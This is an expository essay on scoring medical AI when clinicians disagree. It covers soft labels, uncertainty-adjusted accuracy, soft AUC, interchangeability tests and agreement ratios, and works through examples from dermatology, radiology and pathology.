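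Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, connect the argument to a wider debate in machine learning. They cite Basile and colleagues (2021) and Plank (2022), who call for common methods of handling disagreement because most researchers treat disagreement as noise to remove from the labels. They also cite Cabitza and colleagues (2020) among the evidence that uncertain labels are one reason many published results fail to reproduce.

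### Cells with no sharp boundary between them

Plasma cells in bone marrow range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, so a better microscope may not settle whether a borderline cell should count. Gitau draws on the physician Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientists establish facts within "thought collectives", communities with shared training and habits of seeing. In Gitau's view, when two haematologists disagree about a cell, neither is simply wrong, because nobody has fully written down the standard they share. A majority vote leaves no record that the cell was borderline.

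Suppose two patients each have a smear of 500 cells, of which 45 are clearly plasma cells and ten are borderline. In the first smear, six in ten haematologists would count each borderline cell as a plasma cell, so a majority vote includes all ten and plasma cells make up 11% of the smear. In the second, four in ten would, so the vote includes none and the figure is 9%. Only the first patient meets the 10% criterion for myeloma. Adding up the vote shares instead gives 10.2% and 9.8%, which are still on opposite sides of the threshold but visibly close to it.

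Soft labels do not solve every problem Gitau raises, such as developers losing track of local conventions when they merge datasets from several hospitals. If every haematologist at one hospital counts a certain kind of cell and nobody at another does, the merged label will be 50%, although no haematologist at either hospital is in doubt. To avoid this, a developer would have to record who gave each answer as well as how many gave it.

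The argument also applies better to cells than to patients, because how to classify a borderline cell may be a matter of convention, but whether a patient will fall ill without treatment is not. Following patients over time could show which way of counting cells predicts illness better, and haematologists would then have a reason to prefer it.

### Scoring a program against many possible distributions

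Stutz and colleagues developed a way to score a program when experts disagree, and tested it on photographs of skin conditions. The dataset has 16,225 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, including 1,939 set aside for testing. At least three dermatologists reviewed each case. Each dermatologist gave a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions the patient might have, with ties allowed. The program had to choose from 419 conditions.

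The simpler of their two methods has four steps:

1. Give each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Tied conditions share the weight. Add up the weights for each condition and divide by the total, which gives one probability distribution over the conditions.
2. Draw 1,000 distributions at random around that one, to reflect doubt about whether these few lists represent expert opinion accurately.
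3. In each draw, note which condition comes first.
4. Check how often the program's answer includes that condition. In the main results, the program's answer was its top three diagnoses.

The reliability parameter sets how closely the draws cluster around the original distribution, and reflects how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. Annotation certainty is the probability that the leading condition ranks first in a draw. If one condition ranks first in 900 of 1,000 draws, annotation certainty is 90%. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the share of draws in which the program's answer includes the condition ranked first, averaged over all cases.

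Here is a small example with three readers and two conditions.

| | First choice | Second choice | Weight for melanoma | Weight for mole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Melanoma | Mole | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reader B | Mole | Melanoma | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reader C | Melanoma | – | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Share | | | 62.5% | 37.5% |

With a reliability of 8, the method treats the three lists as eight independent votes, five for melanoma and three for a mole. Melanoma's share might then be 70% in one draw and 45% in the next. The next table shows the effect of trusting the readers more.

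| Reliability | Annotation certainty | Score for answering "melanoma" | Score for answering "mole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 85% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row shows ordinary scoring, which counts "melanoma" as right and "mole" as wrong. A developer who uses a single label has therefore chosen unlimited reliability, probably without realising it.

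The bottom row also shows the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. Annotation uncertainty is doubt about the readers, who may be careless, inexperienced or too few. Inherent uncertainty is ambiguity in the case, such as a photograph that does not show enough to distinguish two conditions. With unlimited reliability, annotation certainty reaches 100%, but the distribution is still 62.5% to 37.5%. High annotation certainty therefore means only that researchers know which diagnosis the experts favour, even if the margin is narrow.

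In practice the two are hard to separate. Low certainty may come from an ambiguous photograph or from unclear instructions to the readers. Agreement can also be misleading. If dermatologists as a whole would split evenly between two diagnoses, three chosen at random will still all agree a quarter of the time.

The weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3 are also rather arbitrary, as Stutz and colleagues acknowledge. Their second method, a Plackett–Luce model, assumes that each dermatologist builds a list by drawing conditions one at a time, with more plausible conditions more likely to be drawn first. If melanoma has a plausibility of 60%, a mole 30% and a haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) 10%, a list that starts with melanoma and then mole has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.45. The method estimates the plausibilities from the lists. Both methods assume that the dermatologists' lists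 are independent once the plausibilities are fixed, and treat every dermatologist as equally reliable, whereas a latent class model estimates each reader's error rates separately.

### How much the skin results changed

For one photograph, five of six dermatologists included melanoma in their lists, but only two put it first or tied for first. The simple weights give haemangioma 33% and melanoma 27%, so the single label would be haemangioma. Program A's top three were an atypical mole, haemangioma and an ordinary mole, while program B's were haemangioma, an ordinary mole and melanoma. Ordinary scoring marks both programs as correct because both lists include haemangioma, although most patients would prefer the program that mentioned melanoma. Uncertainty-adjusted scoring gives program B 0.99 or 1, depending on the method, and program A only 0.52 or 0.70, because melanoma comes first in many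 of the draws.

Annotation certainty was well below 100% for at least a quarter of the cases in the test set. By comparison, in a standard set of 10,000 everyday photographs with about 50 labels each, it was below 99% for only 178. At medium reliability, a skin program's accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Accuracy was typically higher with single labels than with the adjusted measure.

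Four points is a modest change, though it could decide which of two similar programs a developer keeps. The change was much larger when Stutz and colleagues required a program's top two or three diagnoses to match the dermatologists' exactly. Accuracy fell sharply, and the order of the four programs changed. This was partly because an exact match among 419 conditions is very hard to achieve, but also because the programs' second and third suggestions were often poor, which could frighten a patient for no reason.

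The risk level of many cases was also uncertain. Each of the 419 conditions has a fixed risk level of low, medium or high, but these cases had evidence for conditions at more than one level. Developers often report accuracy on high-risk cases separately, but the photograph above would belong in that group only in the draws where melanoma came first.

Two dermatologists informally reviewed some of the least certain cases and blamed most of the disagreement on missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a little on readers' mistakes. If they are right, hiring more readers would not have produced clearer labels. The method's main weakness is that nobody knows the correct reliability. Stutz and colleagues suggest reporting results for a range of values, which reflects this uncertainty but leaves a hospital without a single accuracy figure for comparing products.

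Some programs give a list of diagnoses that is meant to contain the right one in a chosen share of cases. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) describes a test on skin photographs in which researchers used voted labels to set that share at 72%. When they checked the lists against the experts' own diagnoses, the lists fell short of the target by an average of 10%. Using labels drawn at random from the spread of expert opinion closed the gap.

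### Measures that use vote shares directly

A simpler approach puts the vote shares into the usual formulas. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object that current practice treats an image the same way whether six of ten experts called it positive or all ten did. They propose soft versions of two common measures, including the AUC, which depends on how a program ranks the cases.

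Let p be the share of experts who called a case positive. The soft AUC takes every pair of cases that the program ranked one above the other:

soft AUC = sum of [p of the higher case × (1 − p of the lower case)] / (total of p × total of (1 − p))

Suppose one X-ray has ten positive votes out of ten and another has six. A program gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 of a correct pair if it ranks the unanimous X-ray higher, and 0.6 × 0 = 0 if it ranks it lower. With majority labels, both X-rays are positive, so their order doesn't affect the score. When every p is 0 or 1, the soft AUC equals the ordinary AUC.

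Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on three skin-lesion tasks and six chest X-ray tasks. Soft scores were generally lower and closer together than ordinary scores, and on several tasks a different network came first. In one X-ray dataset, an older network, VGG-16, came first on collapsed lung, pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening. On one collapsed-lung task, the ordinary AUC accounted for less than half of the variation in the soft AUC. But with only four networks, one or two close scores can have a large effect on such figures.

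Lionetti and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the experts' answers and found that the soft measures gave more consistent rankings. This makes sense because replacing one reader in a 3–2 split can reverse a majority label but changes the vote share by only 20 percentage points. Stable rankings are useful to a developer choosing between programs, but they don't show that the preferred program is better for patients. The researchers say the clinical effects still need study.

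Ordinary accuracy can become almost meaningless when experts are evenly split. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in such cases an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If half of all dermatologists would say "melanoma" and half would say "mole", a coin toss will match a randomly chosen dermatologist half the time.

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye et al., 2024) reports results from two sets of skin cases that partly fit this argument. In the first set, when a panel of three dermatologists agreed unanimously, comparison dermatologists included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 92% of cases, and the AI did so in 82%. When all three panel members disagreed, the figures were 62% and 63%, so the dermatologists' advantage disappeared. In the second set,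 the comparison dermatologists were still 11 percentage points ahead of the AI when the panel disagreed completely. Disputed labels can therefore still provide some information about who is better at the task.

### Tests that give partial credit

Medical educators had to score questions with uncertain answers long before AI developers did. In a script concordance test, a student reads a short description of a patient and a proposed diagnosis or treatment, then a new piece of information, such as a laboratory result. The student rates how the new information changes the proposal's likelihood, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians has answered the same questions, and the student gets credit in proportion to how many of them chose the same rating.

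Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. The usual scoring gives full credit for the most popular rating, so a student gets 1 point for +1, half a point for 0, a sixth of a point for +2 and nothing for −2. A minority opinion therefore counts as partly right, but a student who always picks the most popular rating gets full marks without having to know how many experts chose each rating.

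McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models 750 of these questions from ten datasets, covering specialties such as emergency medicine, surgery and psychiatry. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

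| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The better models matched or beat students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose −2 and +2 too often, and often failed to recognise when new information should make no difference. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible, but the evidence is mixed. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, noted that o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored below GPT-4o. However, o3, which is also a reasoning model, ranked first.

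Developers have since replaced all these models, which date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The test is still in use, and *Medmarks* (2026), a large collection of medical tests for language models, includes it. A higher score could reflect better judgement, but a model might also gain points by learning to avoid −2 and +2, if the panels seldom choose those answers.

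Experts' second choices also matter in decisions about treatment. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared language models with the St. Gallen 2025 panel, a group of experts on early breast cancer. The models agreed with the panel's first choice on 54% to 64% of questions. Agreement rose to between 77% and 89% when the researchers counted the top two choices and left out questions with only two options. The higher figures are only partly reassuring, because random guessing would reach 67% under the same rule on a question with three options.

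### When all the experts make the same mistake

If ten radiologists read a scan and all miss a tumour, the soft label is "0% cancer", which is wrong and shows no uncertainty. A program that gave the patient a 30% chance of cancer would score worse than one that gave 0%. As with discussion panels, adding readers helps only if the scan shows some trace of the tumour.

The reliability parameter does little to protect against this. In the simpler method used by Stutz and colleagues, a condition that no dermatologist listed gets no weight in any of the draws, however little the researchers trust the dermatologists. The parameter adds uncertainty only about the order of the listed conditions.

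Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for mistakes that AI and dermatologists share when diagnosing skin lesions from magnified photographs. They trained five types of neural network and found 823 images that all five got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all five networks had got right. Most of the labels whose source the researchers could trace came from laboratory examination of the tissue, so they were largely independent of anyone's reading of the photograph.

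On the difficult images where most of the dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis, the majority recognised none of the 14 basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. It recognised 31 of the 58 melanomas and called 18 others moles. On the easier images, it recognised nine of ten melanomas. Cino and colleagues selected images that the networks had failed on, so these figures greatly exaggerate how often dermatologists err in ordinary work. But they show that experts and networks can fail on the same images, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

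Supporters of soft labels can reasonably reply that a majority vote would also have labelled those 18 melanomas as moles, while a soft label would have recorded any votes for melanoma. The dermatologists agreed less on the difficult images, with a kappa of 0.275 compared with 0.456 on the others, so the spread of opinion would often have given some warning. Cino and colleagues report the majority diagnoses without the vote counts for each image, so it is unclear how many of the 18 had at least one vote for melanoma.

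Supporters can also argue that a soft label describes what experts can conclude from the photograph, which is a different matter from what a laboratory test would show. This position is consistent, but it limits what a developer can claim. Even a program that reproduces the spread of opinion perfectly has learned only how dermatologists' opinions would divide, including in cases where most of them would be wrong.

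### Why a share of votes is not a probability of disease

A label of "60% melanoma" means that 60% of the readers chose melanoma, not that the patient has a 60% chance of having it. Suppose ten radiologists each think that a woman has a 30% chance of cancer. If each has to choose the likelier answer, all ten will say "no cancer" and the soft label will be 0%. If they are instead deciding whether to recall her for more tests, and they recall anyone with at least a 5% chance, all ten will say "recall" and the label will be 100%, even though their estimate of her risk is the same.

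Two positive readings out of three give a soft label of 67% however common the disease is. But the same readings imply a lower chance of disease where the disease is rarer, as the earlier example of three equally accurate readers showed.

One remedy is to ask each expert for a probability instead of a vote. The dermatologists in the skin study rated their confidence in each diagnosis, but Stutz and colleagues converted the ratings to ranks because different dermatologists' ratings were not comparable. As a result, a second choice gets half the weight of the first whether the dermatologist thought it almost as likely or very unlikely.

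A better remedy is to check vote shares against later evidence. If researchers have biopsies for a representative sample of lesions, they can calculate what proportion of those with a 3–2 vote turned out to be melanoma, and label similar cases with that figure. A patient could then learn her risk of melanoma as well as how the experts voted. But the label would depend on biopsies as well as opinion, and the method works only for conditions that have a later test. There may be no such test for a borderline plasma cell, in which case the vote share can only describe how haematologists classify it.

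## The view that an AI need only agree with experts as well as they agree with each other

The first four views all require a label for each case, even if the label is only a probability. On the fifth view, researchers can test an AI without labels by replacing one of the readers with it and checking whether disagreement grows.

The main argument for this view is that patients already live with disagreement between clinicians. If two radiologists differ on a fifth of scans, a patient's diagnosis depends partly on which of them reads the scan. A program that differs from those radiologists no more often than they differ from each other doesn't add to the uncertainty, and researchers can establish this without knowing which radiologist is right.

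### The interchangeability test

Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, set out the standard version of this comparison. For a diagnosis with separate categories, it is a subtraction:

excess disagreement = how often the AI and a reader differ − how often two readers differ

Suppose two readers differ on 20% of cases, and the AI and a reader differ on 22%, an excess of 2 percentage points. Before the study, the researchers must choose a margin, the largest excess they will accept. The AI passes only if the whole range of plausible values for the true excess falls below that margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points. If the two percentages came from separate samples of 400 cases, the true excess could plausibly be as high as 6.7 points, and the AI would fail. With 2,000 cases in each sample, the upper limit would be about 4.1 points, and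 it would pass. In practice researchers use the same cases for both comparisons, which usually makes the estimate more precise.

Obuchowski and colleagues applied the test to semiautomated software that helps doctors choose the size of a replacement heart valve from CT scans. The software and an expert's manual measurements led to the same valve size 87.6% of the time. When the expert measured the same 109 patients twice by hand, the two measurements led to the same size in 103 patients, or 94.5%. Switching to the software would therefore add about 7 percentage points of disagreement, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 12.2.

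This is a stricter requirement than equal accuracy. Two tests that are each right 90% of the time could be wrong about entirely different patients, so switching between them would change many people's diagnoses. Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard*, criticise a study of spinal MRI for comparing the total number of abnormalities found by a shorter scan with the total found by the standard one, because the totals could match even if the abnormalities were in different patients. Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, instead compared readers' answers item by item, first with both readers using the standard scan and then with one of them using the shorter scan.

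The margin is the least objective part of the test. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views of children's hips, allowed an excess of 3 degrees, which its researchers chose by consensus. Choosing the margin beforehand prevents them from adjusting it to suit the result, but another team could reasonably have chosen 2 degrees.

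### Measurements, outlines and conventional scales

For measurements, the test uses squared differences in place of disagreements. Obuchowski and colleagues show that the result, called the individual equivalence index, then has a simple form:

γ = (average AI reading − average reader's reading)² + AI variance − reader variance

The variances describe how much repeated readings of the same patient vary. Suppose doctors are estimating bone age, the maturity of a child's skeleton, and their readings have a standard deviation of 6 months. A program's readings have a standard deviation of only 3 months but are 5 months too high on average. The index is 25 + 9 − 36 = −2, so the program passes even with a margin of zero, because its consistency offsets its bias. That may be acceptable for one child, but a clinic that adopted the program would start to read every child's bones as about 5 months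 older.

This view is most convincing for bone age. Doctors estimate it by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with pictures in an atlas, so the correct answer is largely whatever a competent user of the atlas would say. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* tested a program in this way against three physicians, and *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* did the same for measurements of the pelvis. Agreement with radiologists is also a fair test of a program that assigns Kellgren–Lawrence grades to knees, but not of one meant to identify painful knees.

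The approach also suits outlines, because the edge of a tumour may be blurred and experts draw it in different places. In *Statistical Testing of Overlap-Based Performance*, Hu, Sahiner and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration adapted the interchangeability test to outlines. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 0.8.

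For each image, the researchers average the Dice scores between the program and each expert, then average the scores between every pair of experts. If the experts average 0.80 with one another and the program averages 0.76 with them, the difference for that image is 0.04. The researchers then average the differences over all images and calculate a confidence interval. Because they compare the two averages on the same image, a faint nodule that lowers everyone's overlap doesn't count against the program. Medicine has no accepted threshold for a good enough Dice score, and this method doesn't require one.

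Hu and colleagues tried this on 124 CT images of lung nodules that four radiologists had outlined. The radiologists' average overlap with each other was 0.76, and a program's average overlap with them was 0.69. The difference was 0.07 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.09), so the program was not interchangeable with the panel. The researchers used only nodules on which all four outlines overlapped, so the result doesn't cover the harder question of whether a nodule is there.

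In simulations with artificial outlines, the test wrongly found a difference about 7% of the time when the program and the experts made the same kinds of errors. When their errors followed different patterns, the test missed the difference 7% of the time on average, mostly because different errors can produce nearly the same overlap. For example, an outline that is slightly too large everywhere may have the same overlap (Dice) score as one that is slightly off-centre, although a radiotherapist using them would treat different tissue.

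Unlike Obuchowski's test, this one also assumes that the program and the experts are equally good unless there is evidence against it. A developer with only a few images might therefore find no significant difference because the study was too small. Hu and colleagues warn that such a result doesn't show that the program and the panel are the same. To claim that they are interchangeable, a developer should set a margin and show that the difference lies within it.

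### Ratios of agreement

Machine-learning researchers have usually preferred ratios. An early example, *Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020), divides a model's disagreement with annotators by the annotators' disagreement with one another. *Learn2Agree* (2021) follows this approach but uses agreement instead of disagreement, so a value above 1 means that the model agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other.

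The ratio of AI-reader disagreement to reader-reader disagreement does not show how many disagreements the AI adds. If an AI and a reader differ on 22% of cases and two readers differ on 20%, the ratio is 1.1 and the AI adds one disagreement in every 50 cases. If the figures are 2.2% and 2%, the ratio is still 1.1, but the AI adds only one in every 500.

Daks and colleagues report that their models exceeded even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. On this measure, the result shows only that the models agreed with the other experts more closely than the best expert did. Suppose that on every case 60% of readers would give one answer and 40% the other. Two readers picked at random differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but a program that always gives the more popular answer differs from a random reader only 40% of the time. The program therefore scores better than the readers,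 whether or not the majority is right about the patient.

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, proposed two ratios for programs that suggest several diagnoses. They are called the relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics, or RPAD and RRAD. If the AI and a doctor each list three diagnoses, there are nine possible pairings. Precision is the share of pairings that match, and recall is the share of cases with at least one match. The researchers calculate these figures between the AI and each doctor and between every pair of doctors, then combine them:

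relative score = [(1 − H) × AI's best match with a doctor + H × AI's average match] / [(1 − H) × worst match between two doctors + H × doctors' average match]

The "hardness", H, runs from 0 to 1 and strongly affects the AI's score. Suppose two doctors agree in 60% of cases on average, but the pair that agrees least does so in only 40%. The AI agrees with the doctors in 54% of cases on average and with its closest doctor in 62%. With H at 1, its score is 54/60, or 0.90, and it fails. With H at 0, its score is 62/40, or 1.55. A score above 1 with H at 0 shows only that the AI agrees with one doctor more often than the two least-agreeing doctors agree with each other.

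Kopanichuk and colleagues tested eight language models on 360 written consultations. Seven resident physicians read each consultation and listed three diagnoses, as did the models. The table gives the results with H at 1.

| Model | Relative precision, first diagnosis only | Relative recall, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| GigaChat-Max | 1.09 | 1.12 |
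| Mistral-Large | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Qwen-72B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Six of the eight models agreed with the residents on recall at least as well as the residents agreed with each other. Kopanichuk and colleagues consider the differences between the top three too small to matter, and developers have since replaced all these models. The more lasting finding is that the residents' agreement with one another varied much more than each model's agreement with them. A model's ordinary score could change several-fold depending on which resident supplied the labels, so there is good reason to compare each model with all seven residents.

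Two details weaken the claim that the best models equal or exceed experts. The doctors wrote their diagnoses in their own words, so the researchers trained another program to decide which ones matched. It judged about 98% of the 1,469 test pairs correctly, partly because most pairs plainly didn't match, but about 9% of the matches it reported were wrong. One published example of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition. Also, in half the consultations a medical expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. The correct diagnosis was known in those 180 cases, so comparing the models' and residents' answers with it would have shown whether closer agreement meant better diagnosis.

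### How the replacement rule affects the result

Researchers can replace human readers with an AI in several ways, and some of the resulting tests are almost useless. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) compared these tests for programs that detect seizures in newborns from recordings of brain activity. The study simulated 116 panels of 30 raters, a mixture of accurate "experts" and inaccurate "non-experts", and tested each rater against the other 29 as if that rater were an AI. A good test should pass the experts and reject the non-experts. The scores below give more weight to panels with more experts.

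| Rule for passing | Weighted accuracy of the test |
|---|---|
| Replacing each rater in turn does not lower kappa too much on average | 0.96–0.99 |
| The same, for a majority of the raters replaced | 0.85–0.93 |
| The same, for every rater replaced | 0.73–0.82 |
| The same, for at least one rater replaced | 0.66 |
| Agreement with the majority label is about as high as agreement among raters | 0.84–0.88 |
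| Differences from individual raters are no larger than the raters' own | 0.66–0.69 |
| Everyone passes | 0.66 |

The "at least one rater" rule did no better than passing everyone, because a poor program can pass by outperforming a single poor rater. The rule requiring success against every rater rejected too many experts. The average rule worked best, and it rejected more non-experts as the share of experts on the panel rose. But Kljajic and colleagues simulated these raters and designed their errors, and real doctors' errors may be harder to tell apart.

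The choice of rule also changed the result for a real seizure detector from 2019, which failed the average rule by a wide margin but passed when the researchers compared its agreement with the majority label to the experts' agreement with one another. That comparison is too easy to pass, because a majority vote removes many individual errors and so is easier to agree with than a single reader. If three readers each err independently on 10% of cases, any two of them differ on 18%, but their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. A program that erred independently on 16% of cases would also differ from the majority on 18%, so it would appear to equal readers who err on only 10%.

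### Programs that see more than the experts, or miss the same things

The most serious objection to this view is that agreement doesn't distinguish a program that is better than the readers from one that is worse. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have a tumour, and every reader sees the same 70 tumours and misses the other 30. Another 100 patients have a harmless mark, and each reader independently reports half of these marks as tumours. Two readers will therefore differ on 50 patients on average, or 5%.

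| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Differs from a reader on | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A behaves exactly like another reader | 70% | 94% | 5% | 0 points |
| Program B makes no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 8% | 3 points |
| Program C misses 30 of the obvious tumours as well as the 30 faint ones, but ignores the harmless marks | 40% | 100% | 8% | 3 points |

With a margin of 2 points, the test passes the program that misses the same tumours as the readers and fails the perfect one. It also gives programs B and C the same result, although B finds every tumour and C misses most of them.

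Omoumi and Obuchowski warn that a new test often makes the same errors as the old one, which makes the new test look more accurate than it is when the old test supplies the labels. Shared errors also raise agreement in an interchangeability test. Omoumi and Obuchowski therefore have to defend interchangeability as a more modest claim than accuracy. A developer who reports agreement instead of accuracy claims only interchangeability, meaning that switching to the program will not change patients' results more than switching doctors would.

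That defence works for a hospital that is satisfied with its readers and wants the same service faster or more cheaply. It works less well when the program is meant to be a second reader. In English breast screening, for example, a program that repeated the first reader's mistakes would add nothing, even if it agreed with experts as well as they agree with each other.

Researchers can also check whether the program or the readers flagged each disputed scan, and follow up those patients. Program B's extra disagreements include 30 scans that it flags and the readers don't, and biopsies would show that all 30 patients have tumours. Program C's would include 30 tumours that are obvious to any reader. This is much cheaper than establishing the truth for all 1,000 patients, but it wouldn't reveal the tumours program A missed, because nobody has flagged them.

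### When the readers barely agree

The test becomes easier as the readers disagree more. Suppose the same share of readers would choose the more popular of two answers on every case. The table shows how a program that tosses a coin would do.

| Readers choosing the more popular answer | Two readers differ | Coin and reader differ | Coin's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 32 points |
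| 80% | 32% | 50% | 18 points |
| 70% | 42% | 50% | 8 points |
| 60% | 48% | 50% | 2 points |

With a margin of 5 points, a coin toss would be interchangeable with readers who split 60–40.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* shows a similar effect with real chest X-rays. The study scored three radiologists and several language models against the majority labels of five other radiologists on 500 images. It used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 seemed nearly equal to the three radiologists, scoring 0.66 to their 0.68. On the 162 images where all five labelling radiologists agreed, Gemini 3 scored 0.35 and the three radiologists 0.70. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the second comparison is fragile.

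The results for medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers are firmer. On the 345 images where the five radiologists agreed, the three other radiologists scored 0.98 and Gemini 3 scored 0.76. On the 50 images where the five split 3–2, Gemini 3 scored slightly higher than the three radiologists, 0.75 to 0.72. A hospital that looked only at the disputed images would have concluded that the model was as good as a radiologist, although it was much worse at recognising devices that all five radiologists could see.

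The paper proposes reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. Supporters of interchangeability can easily do this, since they already need several readers per case. They can also recruit better readers, though Hu and colleagues warn against choosing experts who all trained at one institution, because their near-identical outlines would set an unrealistically high standard. Disputed cases would still be uninformative, because when good readers split almost evenly on a scan, nearly any program will agree with them about as well as they agree with each other. Only evidence from outside the panel can show whether a program is useful on such scans.

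## Whether disagreement is error or real ambiguity

The five views rest on different assumptions about why clinicians disagree. If one reader has made a mistake, the case has a right answer, and researchers can look for it by averaging many readings, by having the readers discuss the case or by estimating their error rates. If the case is ambiguous, the same procedures still produce a label, but that label only records which opinion was more common or more persuasive. A soft label is then the better record, but if the disagreement came from mistakes, it preserves errors that the developer could have removed.

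The votes on a case are not enough to tell error from real ambiguity. Suppose an X-ray shows a fracture and each radiologist has an 80% chance of noticing it. A majority vote will be right 90% of the time with three radiologists and 99% of the time with eleven. Now suppose 80% of pathologists would call a borderline slide atypia because they learned one definition, and 20% would call it benign because they learned another. The majority will choose atypia just as often, and a larger panel will again look more certain, but the extra votes add no information about the patient.

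A case can be ambiguous because the image leaves out a fact that would settle the matter, such as the patient's age, or because the categories have no sharp boundary, as with borderline plasma cells. Stutz and colleagues argue that extra readers or training generally cannot resolve ambiguity in a case. That is true if readers have only the image, but they might easily resolve some of these cases if they knew more about the patient.

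### Three ways in which readers vary

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, use three terms from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein:

- Level noise is a difference in consistent strictness. One radiologist recalls 4% of women for more tests, and another recalls 8% of similar women.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how readers react to particular cases. Two radiologists both recall 6% of women, but one worries more about specks of calcium and the other about distorted tissue, so they recall different women.
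- Occasion noise is inconsistency from day to day. A radiologist recalls a woman on Monday but would not have done so on Thursday.

Developers can correct for level noise by adjusting for each reader's strictness. To separate settled differences between readers from inconsistency within a reader, they need the same reader to see the same case twice. Suppose 100 pathologists split evenly between "benign" and "atypia" on a slide. They may belong to two camps with settled opinions, or all 100 may be undecided. The soft label is 50–50 in both situations, but on a second reading the pathologists with settled opinions would all repeat their answers, while the undecided ones would repeat theirs only half the time.

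### Reading the same slide twice

In a follow-up to the breast biopsy study described earlier, 49 pathologists reread the same 60 slides at least nine months later. The table compares how often they agreed with their own first readings and with one another.

| Diagnosis | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
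| Atypia | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 84% | 77% |

Pathologists agreed with themselves only a little more often than with their colleagues. For atypia, two pathologists differed 57% of the time, and one pathologist's two readings of the same slide differed 47% of the time, or about four-fifths as often. For the other diagnoses, one pathologist's readings differed 70% to 76% as often as two pathologists' did.

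This is strong evidence against the idea that pathologists mostly belong to camps with settled opinions. It also affects how to interpret a soft label, because many of the 27 pathologists who divided between benign, atypia and DCIS on one slide might have given a different answer on another day.

However, inconsistency does not prove that a pathologist made a mistake. Inconsistency was by far most common for atypia, which lies between benign tissue and DCIS. A small change in judgement can change the diagnosis of a slide near the boundary between two diagnoses, but not that of an obvious cancer. A pathologist may waver on a slide near the boundary out of inattention, or because the evidence for the two diagnoses is evenly balanced.

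### Disagreements that remain after discussion

Discussion should remove mistakes more easily than ambiguity, so the disagreements that remain can help researchers distinguish the two. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tried this approach with overnight recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. Sleep technologists divide each recording into 30-second windows and assign each window to wakefulness, REM (rapid eye movement) sleep or one of three stages of non-REM sleep.

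The researchers recruited 36 technologists and formed 12 panels of three, each with one patient's recording. The technologists first labeled the windows alone, and at least one member of the panel dissented on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%). They then took turns reviewing the disputed windows, and could see their colleagues' labels and reasons but not their names. To enter a label, a technologist had to cite at least one of 36 rules based on the official guidelines and say how well the window met the rule's conditions.

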